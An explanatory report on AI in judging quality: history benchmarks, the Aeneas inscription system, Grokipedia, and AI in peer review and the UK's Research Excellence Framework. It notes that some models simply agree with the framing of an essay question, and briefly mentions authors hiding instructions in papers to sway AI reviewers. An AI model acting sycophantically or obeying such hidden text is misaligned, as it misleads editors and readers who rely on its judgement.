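An AI fact-checker typically splits a text into separate claims, searches for sources on each one and decides whether the sources support it. It would probably find support for every claim in this passage and score it 100%. A fuller account might make ten claims, including the closure of the soup kitchens, but get one wrong by giving 1844 as the year the disease arrived. That account would score 90%, although its readers would understand the famine better.

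The checker might also miss an exaggeration. If the writer changed "in the summer of 1847" to "throughout the famine", the sentence about soup kitchens would become false. Chen and colleagues tested AI judges on scientific claims and found that they missed most changes of this kind.

Checking the use of evidence requires judging what a source can support, as well as finding a sentence that matches the claim. A minister's speech praising the relief effort is good evidence of what the government claimed, but weak evidence of what people in County Mayo received. A checker that looked only for agreement between the speech and the passage being checked would treat both uses as equally sound.

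To catch omissions, an editor could ask an AI to list facts that appear in several standard histories but not in the passage. The list would probably include the closure of the soup kitchens. But any four-sentence account of a famine omits almost everything, so someone would still have to decide which omissions matter.

### Testing knowledge of single facts

*Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, by Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, tested models on facts about more than 600 past societies. The facts came from the Seshat Global History Databank, which historians, archaeologists and research assistants have spent more than a decade compiling. Each question asked whether something, such as writing, was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent in a particular society and period. "Inferred" means direct evidence is missing or sparse but indirect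 evidence points to an answer. The test therefore covered a little of how historians use evidence as well as what they know.

"Present" was the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model could have scored 47% by always choosing it. To prevent this, the researchers worked out the percentage correct for each of the four answers separately and took the average:

balanced accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

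A model that always answered "present" would get (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%, the same as random guessing. Of the seven models tested in August 2024, GPT-4 Turbo did best with 46.0% and the small Llama-3.1-8B did worst with 33.6%. GPT-4 Turbo's score is nearly twice the 25% expected from guessing, though Digital Watch's *AI and LLMs struggle with historical accuracy in advanced tests* describes it as barely better than guessing.

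Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts. They are probably right, but no experts took the test, so nobody knows how a historian would score when answering from memory about 600 societies. The answer key is also somewhat uncertain, because experts had reviewed 14,000 of the 36,000 data points, though the team expected a review of the rest to change fewer than 5%.

The models did better in some parts of the world than others:

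| Region | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| North America | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% | 43.8% |
| East and South-East Asia | 44.7% | 44.1% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% |

The models also did worse on recent centuries. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on 1500 to 2000 CE.

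### Newer models in history exams

Models have improved greatly since 2024, at least on school exams. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the human average was 44.1%. The exams and official answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

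The few mistakes were mostly about evidence and time. One question asked which of three documents was created first. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 were right every time, GPT-5.4 was right once in three attempts, and the other four models were always wrong. They recognised the documents but could not put them in order. On a similar question, most models worked out the order from what the documents described, when they should have considered who wrote them and when. This method can easily go wrong, because a letter about a battle can date from long after it.

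The essays tested the account as a whole, and nearly all the models got close to full marks. But on topics where the examiners expected a counter-argument, models tended to agree with the statement in the question. GPT-5.4 failed to argue against it in 66.7% of its attempts. This hardly affected the marks. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that took the right side. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the model argued well.

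The results were very different on questions set by professional historians. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) tested 18 models on the examinations that selected China's imperial officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions, with an average of 27 marking criteria each. A model's score was the percentage of available points it earned, after deductions for faults such as invented facts.

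The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, scored 28.1 on the questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7, GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode scored 14.1, and Llama 4 Scout scored 2.7. The models were far better at imitating the period, with a top score of 87.1 for writing an essay as a candidate in the Qing dynasty.

Gao and colleagues also tested about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The best models were competitive with them on reasoning, but scored far lower on terms and facts than historians who had access to reference works, so a score of 28 does not mean that a model has 28% of a historian's knowledge. An AI, DeepSeek-R1, did the marking. It was chosen because its marks correlated at 0.77 with historians' marks on a sample of 50 answers. One of the models it marked was a version of DeepSeek-R1, which came second.

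Neither exam tested the strongest models now available, which would probably do better. The exams suggest where to look for mistakes in a newer model's work, but the percentages will soon be out of date.

### Where the written record is thin

A language model gets many chances to learn a fact that thousands of web pages state in different words, but it may never learn one that appears only in a single journal article. It will then predict an answer from societies that seem similar. According to Digital Watch, models in the Seshat test made mistakes about ancient Egypt's army and armour because they extrapolated from prominent but irrelevant information.

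Uneven training data may explain the low scores for sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania. The Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute behind the test, suggests that the data overemphasises some histories and neglects others. In the Polish exam, almost every model did worse on Polish history than on world history, by as much as 10.8 percentage points. The gap was negligible for the two best models, which suggests that better models can partly overcome this problem. On the Chinese questions, models trained on large amounts of Chinese text mostly did better than the others, although Gemini was an exception.

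But in the Seshat results, the models did not always do better where more text survives. Europe has an enormous written record, yet it ranked sixth of the eight regions for GPT-4 Turbo. The models also did worse on recent centuries than on the Neolithic period, which has far fewer records. Hauser and colleagues suggest that this is because recent history is more complex. The questions about later periods may also be harder, since it takes little knowledge to say that a farming village in 7000 BCE had no written laws.

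Developers also cannot use all the text that exists. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the English-speaking past, notes that the texts available for training peak between 1831 and 1930. Publishers printed a lot in those years, and copyright makes texts from 1931 onwards harder to obtain, especially in English. A model could therefore be trained on more Victorian opinions about Africa than later African scholarship that corrected them. This would affect the emphasis of its answers even when its dates were right.

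One remedy is to give the model the relevant documents rather than rely on what it learned in training. Willison (2025), commenting on a historian's experiments with AI, points out that all of them supplied original sources. So a checker with the author's sources should be more reliable for an editor than one without them. But good documents are hard to find where the record is thin. In the Chinese test, seven commercial models averaged 20.2 when they could search for background material and 23.8 when given a prompt that set out professional standards. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower score to a shortage of good historical texts in the collections that the models searched.

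### Aeneas and Latin inscriptions

Aeneas is an AI system for studying Latin inscriptions, which Google DeepMind developed with historians at British and Greek universities and published in Nature in July 2025. The inscriptions include epitaphs, laws and curses, and date from the 7th century BCE to the 8th century CE. Many are damaged, and historians want to know what the missing words were, and when and where the text was written.

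Historians usually answer these questions by looking for parallels, which are other inscriptions with similar wording, set phrases or origins. If a broken epitaph begins with a formula that appears only on tombs from one province in the 2nd century, it probably comes from that time and place too. Finding parallels can take days and depends on what the historian has already read.

Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) explains how the AI system Aeneas finds related inscriptions. The developers combined three databases into a collection of more than 176,000 inscriptions. Aeneas turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its wording, language, date and place, so that related inscriptions get similar numbers. When a historian enters a new text, Aeneas finds the inscriptions with the closest numbers and ranks them by relevance. Separate parts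 of the system then suggest missing letters, estimate the date and assign the text to one of 62 Roman provinces. The part that assigns the province can also use a photograph of the inscription.

The Art Newspaper (2025) reports that Aeneas dated a votive altar from Mainz, Germany, to about 214 CE and correctly placed it in the province of Germania Superior. *Conversing with antiquity*, by Sommerschield, Tsangalidou and Assael, gives the altar's actual date as 211. Aeneas also identified another altar from the same region as a parallel, without any information connecting the two.

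In its developers' tests, Aeneas chose the right province 72% of the time. For gaps of up to ten letters, the right restoration was among its 20 best guesses 73% of the time, though a historian would still have to choose among the 20. When Aeneas did not know how many letters were missing, the figure fell to 58%.

### The trial with historians

Twenty-three people who work with inscriptions, from master's students to professors, took part in a trial using 60 inscriptions. They first tried to restore, date and place the texts by themselves. They then tried with the parallels that Aeneas had found, or with both its parallels and its predictions. Predicting the Past's *Aeneas* and The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist That Can Date and Decode Ancient Latin* give most of the results:

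| | Historians alone | Aeneas alone | Historians with Aeneas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters in restorations | 39.0% | 23.1% | 21.4% |
| Right province | 27.0% | 66.7% | More than 66.7% |
| Average dating error | 31 years | 13 years | 14 years |

Historians using Aeneas did much better than historians working alone, but they restored texts only slightly better than Aeneas alone. In a gap of 100 letters, they would get about two fewer wrong than Aeneas. Their date estimates were about a year less accurate than Aeneas's. The trial is good evidence that Aeneas helps historians, but weaker evidence that historians improve on Aeneas.

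The historians were at a disadvantage because they worked under a time limit, and epigraphers, who specialise in inscriptions, usually know only one region or period of the Roman world well. An expert on Roman Britain with a week to study a British inscription would do better than these averages. The historians had also seen the texts once before they used Aeneas, so some of their improvement could have come from seeing the texts again.

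According to ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*, Aeneas increased the historians' confidence by 44%, and they found it a useful starting point for research in 90% of cases. One participant said the parallels had revealed details that "made all the difference" to restoring and dating a text. Parallels are more useful than a prediction alone because the historian can read them and reject a bad one.

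Trevor Evans, a historian at Macquarie University who writes about Aeneas in *AI for the ancient world* (2025), thinks that restoring missing words is its most exciting feature but probably its least useful. A plausible restoration can lead careless readers to base conclusions on words that nobody carved. In an informal test that supports his concern, Jason Colavito, an independent researcher, removed about a third of a complete inscription from Germany and asked Aeneas to restore it. He told The Debrief that the system got the style, the approximate date and many common words right, but that its names and numbers were "not even close".

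Those mistakes occur because Roman inscriptions repeat the same formulas, so the missing part of a formula is predictable but the name of a particular soldier is not. The name may be what the historian most wants to know. Like other models, Aeneas is weaker where records are thin. Evans notes that it performs better on the periods with the most inscriptions and the most accurate dates.

### Grokipedia

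Grokipedia gives AI a much bigger role in deciding what counts as accurate. Elon Musk launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Grok, the language model made by his company xAI, writes and checks the articles. Musk said the goal was the whole truth, though he accepted that the site would never be perfect. After the launch, readers could suggest corrections, but Grok decided whether to accept them. Wikipedia's volunteers edit its articles directly and argue about disputed changes on public pages.

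Grokipedia's defenders say this human process is the problem. They argue that Wikipedia's active editors are a small, mostly left-wing group whose rules about reliable sources exclude conservative ones. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who later became a critic of it, wants it to abolish its source blacklists. An AI could in principle read far more than any volunteer and apply the same standard to every article.

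This is a reasonable complaint about how editors choose sources, but Grokipedia still depends heavily on those editors. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles it collected were adapted from Wikipedia under its licence. On average, these were 90% similar to the originals. If such an article is accurate, much of the credit belongs to Wikipedia's volunteers, and anything important they left out is probably missing from Grokipedia too.

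The same study found that Grokipedia used a smaller share of reliable sources than Wikipedia and a larger share of unreliable ones. Part of this comparison relied on ratings by Wikipedia's own editors, which Grokipedia's defenders would reject as circular. The study also used a separate set of reliability scores, which makes the finding harder to dismiss. Some of Grokipedia's sources are difficult to defend by any standard: it cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, though these were a tiny fraction of its citations. Wikipedia cited neither.

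Studies disagree about how scholarly Grokipedia's sources are. *What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources than Wikipedia did. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found the opposite. Grokipedia had the lower share of academic citations in 69% of 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles and in 88% of 200 pairs on core topics, which were collected in September 2026. The choice of articles may explain the difference, since Grokipedia could cite more scholarship than Wikipedia overall but less on the subjects people care about most.

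The two studies also seem to conflict on citations, but both can be right. *What did Elon change?* reports that Grokipedia articles are much longer than Wikipedia's and cite twice as many sources, while *Epistemic Substitution* reports that they have fewer citations per 1,000 words. If a Wikipedia article has 60 citations in 3,000 words and Grokipedia's version has 120 in 8,000, Grokipedia has twice as many citations but only 15 per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 20.

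None of these figures measures how many statements are false. An article can cite good sources and misreport them, or cite a poor source for a correct date. To compare the two encyclopaedias on history, researchers would have to ask specialists to check matched articles for factual errors, faulty citations and omissions. They would need to remove the encyclopaedias' names first, because many of the specialists would already have an opinion of Musk or Wikipedia.

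Grokipedia's handling of corrections is a weakness even if its articles are good. When the same model writes an article and rules on complaints about it, a mistake in its training can affect both the article and the ruling. A reader who objects that the famine passage omits the closure of the soup kitchens may be told that every sentence is correct. Wikipedia's editors can be stubborn too, but they disagree with one another, and anyone can read their arguments.

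### Contested events

Historians often agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. For example, they generally agree on when the soup kitchens closed during the Irish famine, but dispute how much of the death toll was due to government policy, and whether ministers acted from economic doctrine, prejudice or a lack of good options. Figures can also be contested. Hauser and colleagues note that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population range from 50 million to more than 150 million. An AI that answers only "70 million" gives one estimate without telling the reader that others exist.

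Current tests give little idea of how well AI handles such disputes, because they need questions with settled answers. Gao and colleagues discarded questions that were too contested to mark consistently, but kept some criteria that rewarded bringing different views together. The models did worst on these criteria. Most models met between 2% and 12% of them, and the best met 23%.

The Polish essays suggest another danger. If a model tends to agree with the statement it is given, the wording of the question can determine the verdict. An editor might ask whether one manuscript is right that the government did all it could for Ireland, and then whether another is right that the government abandoned the Irish. If the model agreed with both, its judgement of either would be useless. Editors can check for this easily by asking both versions of a question.

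Aeneas deals with disagreement better, at least about dates. Its developers tested it on the *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, which historians have long struggled to date. The historian Alison Cooley, one of the developers, said in Futurism's *When in Rome* that Aeneas "hedged its bets". It gave a range of probabilities with a small peak at 10 to 1 BCE and a larger one at 10 to 20 CE, which match the two main theories.

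A single date would have hidden this. Suppose Aeneas had put a 30% chance on 5 BCE and a 70% chance on 15 CE. The most likely date, 15 CE, would leave out the other theory. The average, about 9 CE, would fall outside both ranges, and neither group of historians supports it.

Thea Sommerschield, who co-led the project, says in Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription* that the two peaks in Aeneas's date estimate reflect the disagreement among experts. But the peaks do not show which experts are right. Aeneas learned from dates that historians had given to other inscriptions, so its estimate is partly a summary of their earlier work. It also cannot make such an estimate for the causes of the Irish famine, because the possible answers are not provinces or years. For such questions, an AI can describe the main interpretations and the evidence for each, and an editor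 can check whether a manuscript deals with them fairly.

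## Research quality: peer review and national assessment

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually asks other researchers in the field to judge whether it is good enough, a process called peer review. Some governments also assess research after publication and use the results to divide money between universities. AI is now used in both, and developers often test it by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how closely the experts agree with each other.

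### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested the consistency of peer review by picking about a tenth of the submissions at random and giving each paper to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

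| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Conflicting verdicts | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Conflicting verdicts if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

The two committees agreed on rejecting most of the papers, so the 23% rate of conflicting verdicts understates how often they disagreed about accepted papers. Of the 302 papers that at least one committee accepted in 2021, both accepted only 99. When one committee accepted a paper, there was about an even chance that the other would have rejected it.

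Committees could mark a verdict as a close call, and if conflicts involving such verdicts count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. On 24 papers, though, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. Co-authors were not much more consistent. When they ranked papers they had written together, they disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time.

The NeurIPS committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked out 29 for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, with three in common. This may be partly because choosing highlights also involves guessing what a wide audience will enjoy. But it fits the suspicion that experts who can tell good novels from bad ones may not agree on how to rank the very good ones.

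Cortes and Lawrence trace the conflicts to differences of opinion. Their model splits each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general harshness or leniency + reviewer's own view of the paper

Once they had removed differences in reviewers' harshness, the shared view and the reviewer's own view each accounted for about half of the variation in scores. This may overstate how much reviewers agree. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.5, the earlier formula for averaging raters implies that the averages of two groups of three should correlate at about 0.75. In the experiment, the two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, so that the committee's shared opinion could be mistaken for the paper's quality.

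Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also found no significant relation between the scores of 414 accepted papers and how often other researchers had cited them. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to the reviewers, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any relation harder to see. Citations also measure popularity, not just quality.

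Greater consistency would not necessarily make the verdicts more valid. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. They add that varied mistakes may be better than consistent ones, which can shut out the same type of paper every time.

Raw agreement with human verdicts is therefore a poor test of an AI reviewer. The two committees of 2021 reached the same verdict on 77.0% of papers. Because the committees rejected most papers, a program that rejected every paper would have matched a committee's verdicts about 77.3% of the time. Checking whether an AI reviewer's comments on a paper are correct is more informative.

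### The AAAI-26 pilot

The 2026 AAAI conference was the first major conference to give an official AI review to every paper in its full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how they built the system and what people thought of the results. The conference needed more than 28,000 committee members to handle its submissions, nearly three times as many as the year before.

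The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations to accept or reject. Each of the 22,977 papers also had at least two human reviews, so the AI did not replace any human reviewers. Senior committee members could read all the reviews before deciding which papers went through to a second round.

The system gave a language model each paper both as a PDF and as plain text. The model examined the paper in five stages, covering its framing of the problem, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and wrote a final version. An automatic check looked for problems such as a review that revealed the authors' names, and a person inspected the serious ones. The batch took less than a day.

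The separate stages seem to have mattered. Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in published papers, one at a time, and then checked which ones the reviews caught. The full system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt asking for a review. It did best on errors of correctness, catching 76.4%, and worst on errors about a paper's significance, catching 44.8%. No human reviewers took the test, so it doesn't show how either method compares with people.

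Each review cost less than $1, so the whole pilot cost less than $23,000. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, covered the cost by donating credits for its models. A large conference could afford this itself, but a company that sells language models gains if conferences come to rely on them. The team that built the system also reported the results. An independent evaluation would be more convincing, though neither the sponsorship nor the team's dual role makes the results wrong.

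### What people thought of the AI reviews

Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to fill in a questionnaire about each review, human or AI, and received 5,834 responses. One person could rate several reviews. Respondents marked their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on three. These are the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages:

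| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Making technical errors | 0.22 worse |
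| Giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

The AI reviews were useful to 53.9% of respondents and not useful to 20.2%. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly, which matches the results of the test with planted errors.

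The survey is good evidence that many people at the conference welcomed the AI reviews, but its averages should be interpreted cautiously. The 2,009 responses about AI reviews covered at most 9% of those reviews, and respondents were self-selected. Committee members supplied most of the ratings of AI reviews, while authors supplied most of the ratings of human reviews. Authors may resent human reviewers who recommended rejection, and the AI made no recommendations. The AI's advantage was larger among authors than among committee members.

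A preference survey also cannot show whether a criticism was correct. An author might prefer a long, detailed review without noticing that it misread an equation. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, which could have made them kinder or harsher. Nor can the survey show whether AAAI accepted better papers as a result. Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper, but they may not notice everything that influences them. A better test would be to give AI reviews to a random half of the papers and compare the decisions.

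### Scientists check the criticisms

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, checked whether AI reviewers' criticisms were correct. They took 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, along with the original human reviews, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the versions that the human reviewers had seen. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files, read the authors' code and search the web, except the publishers' sites.

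Next, 45 scientists in matching fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones, and decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with at least some significance. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
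|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their criticisms passed all three tests. Only GPT-5.2's lead in that share was statistically significant. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 at least as good as the best human in 48.6% of cases.

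The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, which may have favoured them. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, and a human reviewer who adds six small corrections to three serious objections lowers the share of significant criticisms without making the review any less useful. Kim and colleagues, however, consider the limit a handicap for the AI. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI. Significance was partly a matter of opinion, since two scientists who rated the same criticism chose the same level of significance only 59.9% of the time.

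The journals that reviewed the 82 papers eventually published all of them. The study therefore tests whether AI reviewers can improve publishable papers, but not whether they can recognise papers that should be rejected, which is much of the work of reviewing for a conference like NeurIPS.

### What AI reviewers found and missed

The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods. They were also impressed that the AI read the authors' code, which busy human reviewers seldom do. In a paper about using neural networks to model electrons, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the published algorithm and code, and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer had noticed this. The scientist who rated the criticism admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

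Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26.0% matched nothing in any human review of the same paper. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, nearly the same share as for criticisms that human reviewers had also made, but considered fewer of them highly significant.

Kim and colleagues sorted the complaints about AI reviewers into 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper because outsiders could not reproduce its analysis from the published details. This was true, but a scientist explained that experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep such details internally and do not expect authors to publish them. CERN's custom may be the real problem, and an outsider may be well placed to say so, but the paper's authors could not change it on their own, so the criticism was of little use to them.

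Other criticisms were false. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in its climate models, but the paper described the correction in its methods section and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues think such mistakes happen when a model reads more long files than it can hold at once and replaces parts of them with summaries. The scientists recorded 37 complaints of this kind. They are easy to check, but an editor or someone else still has to search the paper.

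Newer models may not have solved these problems. Kim and colleagues turned their ratings into an automatic test, in which one AI judges another's reviews. The test measures how many of the soundest human criticisms an AI reviewer also makes, and how many of its own criticisms are sound. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4's criticisms were sound 93.8% of the time, but it made only 26.6% of the soundest human ones. It seems to have become more cautious rather than more perceptive, though its score might also reflect the AI judge's preferences.

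### Three AI reviewers are not a panel

Editors ask several people to review a paper because each may notice something different. Kim and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers offer the same variety. They took every pair of criticisms that two reviewers had made of the same paper, and counted a match if both made the same point about the same thing. Between AI reviewers, 21.0% of pairs matched, compared with 3.1% between human reviewers. (Their detailed analysis gives 20.9% and 3.4%.)

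These percentages are shares of all possible pairs of criticisms, so they are low even when two reviewers agree completely. If each reviewer makes four criticisms, there are 16 pairs, and only four of them (25%) match even if the lists are identical. The AI reviewers made 4.2 criticisms each on average, so a figure of 21% means that two of them said much the same things.

The length of the reviews also affects the comparison with people. Multiplying the matching rate by the length of the second review gives the average number of matches for each criticism in the first:

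AI reviewers: 0.210 × 4.2 ≈ 0.9

human reviewers: 0.031 × 8.8 ≈ 0.3

By this rough measure, AI reviewers repeat each other about three times as much as human reviewers do, rather than nearly seven times. That is still a large difference, especially since each of the three models came from a different company.

Repetition limits what an editor gains from a second and third AI reviewer. A single AI made 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, slightly more than the 25.8% that another human made. If three AI reviewers each found 27.1% independently, together they would find

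1 − (1 − 0.271)³ ≈ 0.61

or about 61%. In fact they found 46.3%. Some of this shortfall would occur with any reviewers, because certain faults are easier to spot than others. But an author with three AI reviewers and no human ones would miss more than half of what human reviewers would have said.

The bigger risk is that an editor treats agreement among AI reviewers as confirmation. An objection that three human reviewers raise independently is probably worth taking seriously, but three AI reviewers that object to the same experiment may share a misunderstanding. A single AI reviewer on a human panel doesn't cause this problem. Its criticisms matched those of human reviewers only slightly more often than human reviewers' criticisms matched each other. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend adding AI to human panels rather than replacing the human reviewers.

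### AI reviews under human names

The AAAI reviews were labelled as AI-generated, but many reviewers use AI without telling anyone. According to the headline of a 2026 Nature article by Miryam Naddaf, cited by Biswas and colleagues, more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. This use could range from correcting a review's grammar to having a chatbot write it.

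The best evidence from a single journal comes from Organization Science, which publishes management research. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, ran the AI detector Pangram on 10,389 reviews that the journal had received since 2021. By early 2026, more than 30% showed some use of AI. Some of these reviewers may have formed their own opinions and asked a chatbot only to tidy the wording, so the share of reviews in which AI did the judging could be lower.

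Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that reviews with more AI writing paid more attention to theory and less to data. These reviews were also much harder to read. Reviews written mostly by AI covered a narrower range of topics. The shifts in topic were modest, and the measure was crude because it counted words such as "mechanism" and "sample". But if reviewers neglect the data, perhaps nobody else will check it before publication.

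This seems to conflict with the praise for AI reviewers' statistical checks in the study by Kim and colleagues. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Those AI reviewers had the authors' files and code, and had to quote evidence for each point. A reviewer in a hurry is more likely to paste a manuscript into a chatbot and ask for a review. Wu, Jiang and colleagues note in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) that simple prompts tend to produce generic and overly positive feedback. AAAI's purpose-built system also caught many more errors than a single prompt did. Good results from such systems therefore do little to justify reviewers' private use of chatbots.

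If chatbots are too positive, reviewers' undeclared use of them could help weak papers. Russo Latona and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, report that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. Gartenberg and colleagues found little evidence that AI-assisted reviews affected rejections at *Organization Science*, but their estimate is imprecise and compatible with fully AI-written reviews making rejection anywhere from about 8 percentage points less likely to 17 points more likely.

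Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that the journal's editors ignored the AI reviews and relied on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. That takes effort, and editors elsewhere may have less time for it. Submissions to this journal rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared, and it doubled its active senior editors to about 60. People also do not always resist a fluently written AI opinion, as the section on automation bias explains.

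Undeclared AI use in peer review is worse than declared use, even when the reviews are identical, because it can mislead the editor about how many people have read the paper. An editor with three reviews under human names may believe that three people have read it when two of the reviews came from chatbots. Those two will probably make similar points, and the editor will have no reason to discount the agreement. Labelled AI reviews like AAAI's do not stop reviewers from secretly using AI, but they remove one excuse for it, since the editor already has an AI's opinion.

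AI reviewing also gives authors a new way to cheat. Some have tried to sway AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their papers, in text that human readers cannot see.

### The Research Excellence Framework

Britain judges its universities' research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which influences how the government distributes about £2 billion a year. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* puts the cost of the 2021 exercise at about £471 million, or an average of £3 million per participating institution. If one exercise guides seven years of funding, its cost is about 3% of the money it helps to distribute. The next exercise, REF 2029, will probably cost more.

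Universities do much of the work themselves, reviewing their staff's research before deciding what to submit. AI is already used in these reviews. Richard Watermeyer, a professor of higher education at Bristol, led a research team that visited 16 universities between June and September 2025. The Centre for Higher Education Transformations' *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025) presents the results. According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Has generative AI already transformed research assessment*, the team held focus groups with more than 200 people responsible for REF work, conducted 32 interviews and surveyed about 400 other staff.

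Some universities were using AI to collect evidence of how their research had affected the wider world, or to help write about those effects. Others had built their own tools or used AI to review and score research. Most of this happened quietly. Liam Earney is a director at Jisc, the digital agency for British universities, which co-wrote the study. Earney writes in *Generative AI and the REF* that many staff did not know how much AI their own institutions were using.

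Scoring is the most consequential of these uses. A university can leave a paper out of its submission because of a low internal score, and the national panel will never see it. An AI score used this way works like a publisher's screen, even if the university calls it advice. The author may not know that an AI has scored the paper.

### Who objects, and why

Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) reports that two-thirds of the survey's respondents strongly disagreed with using AI to help universities assess their own research for the REF, and three-quarters strongly disagreed with its use by the national panels. The most popular use was help with case studies about the effects of research, but only 23% supported it.

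Opposition was strongest in the arts, humanities and social sciences, and among people who rarely or never used AI. Administrative staff tended to be much more enthusiastic. One explanation is that people distrust what they have not tried. Another is that people who would have to organise the assessment notice the savings, while those whose work would be assessed notice the risks. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its roughly 400 volunteers may not represent all staff.

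Humanities scholars also have good reason to object, because the main tests of AI reviewers come from computer science and the natural and health sciences. Kim and colleagues, for example, included no humanities papers. Finding a data leak in a biologist's code does not show that an AI can assess an interpretation of a medieval poem. The studies of fiction and history described earlier suggest that AI does worst at this kind of judgement.

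Universities also differ in the resources they have for AI. Well-funded institutions can build their own tools, and staff at poorer ones feared falling behind. The report therefore recommends a shared, high-quality AI platform for all universities. This would be fairer, but if every university used the platform to choose its submissions, it could disadvantage the same kinds of research everywhere.

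A stronger case for AI scoring applies to whole departments. Suppose an AI's score for a single paper is typically wrong by one star on the REF's four-star scale, and that the errors are random and independent. The average for a department with 50 papers would typically be wrong by only

1 / √50 ≈ 0.14 stars

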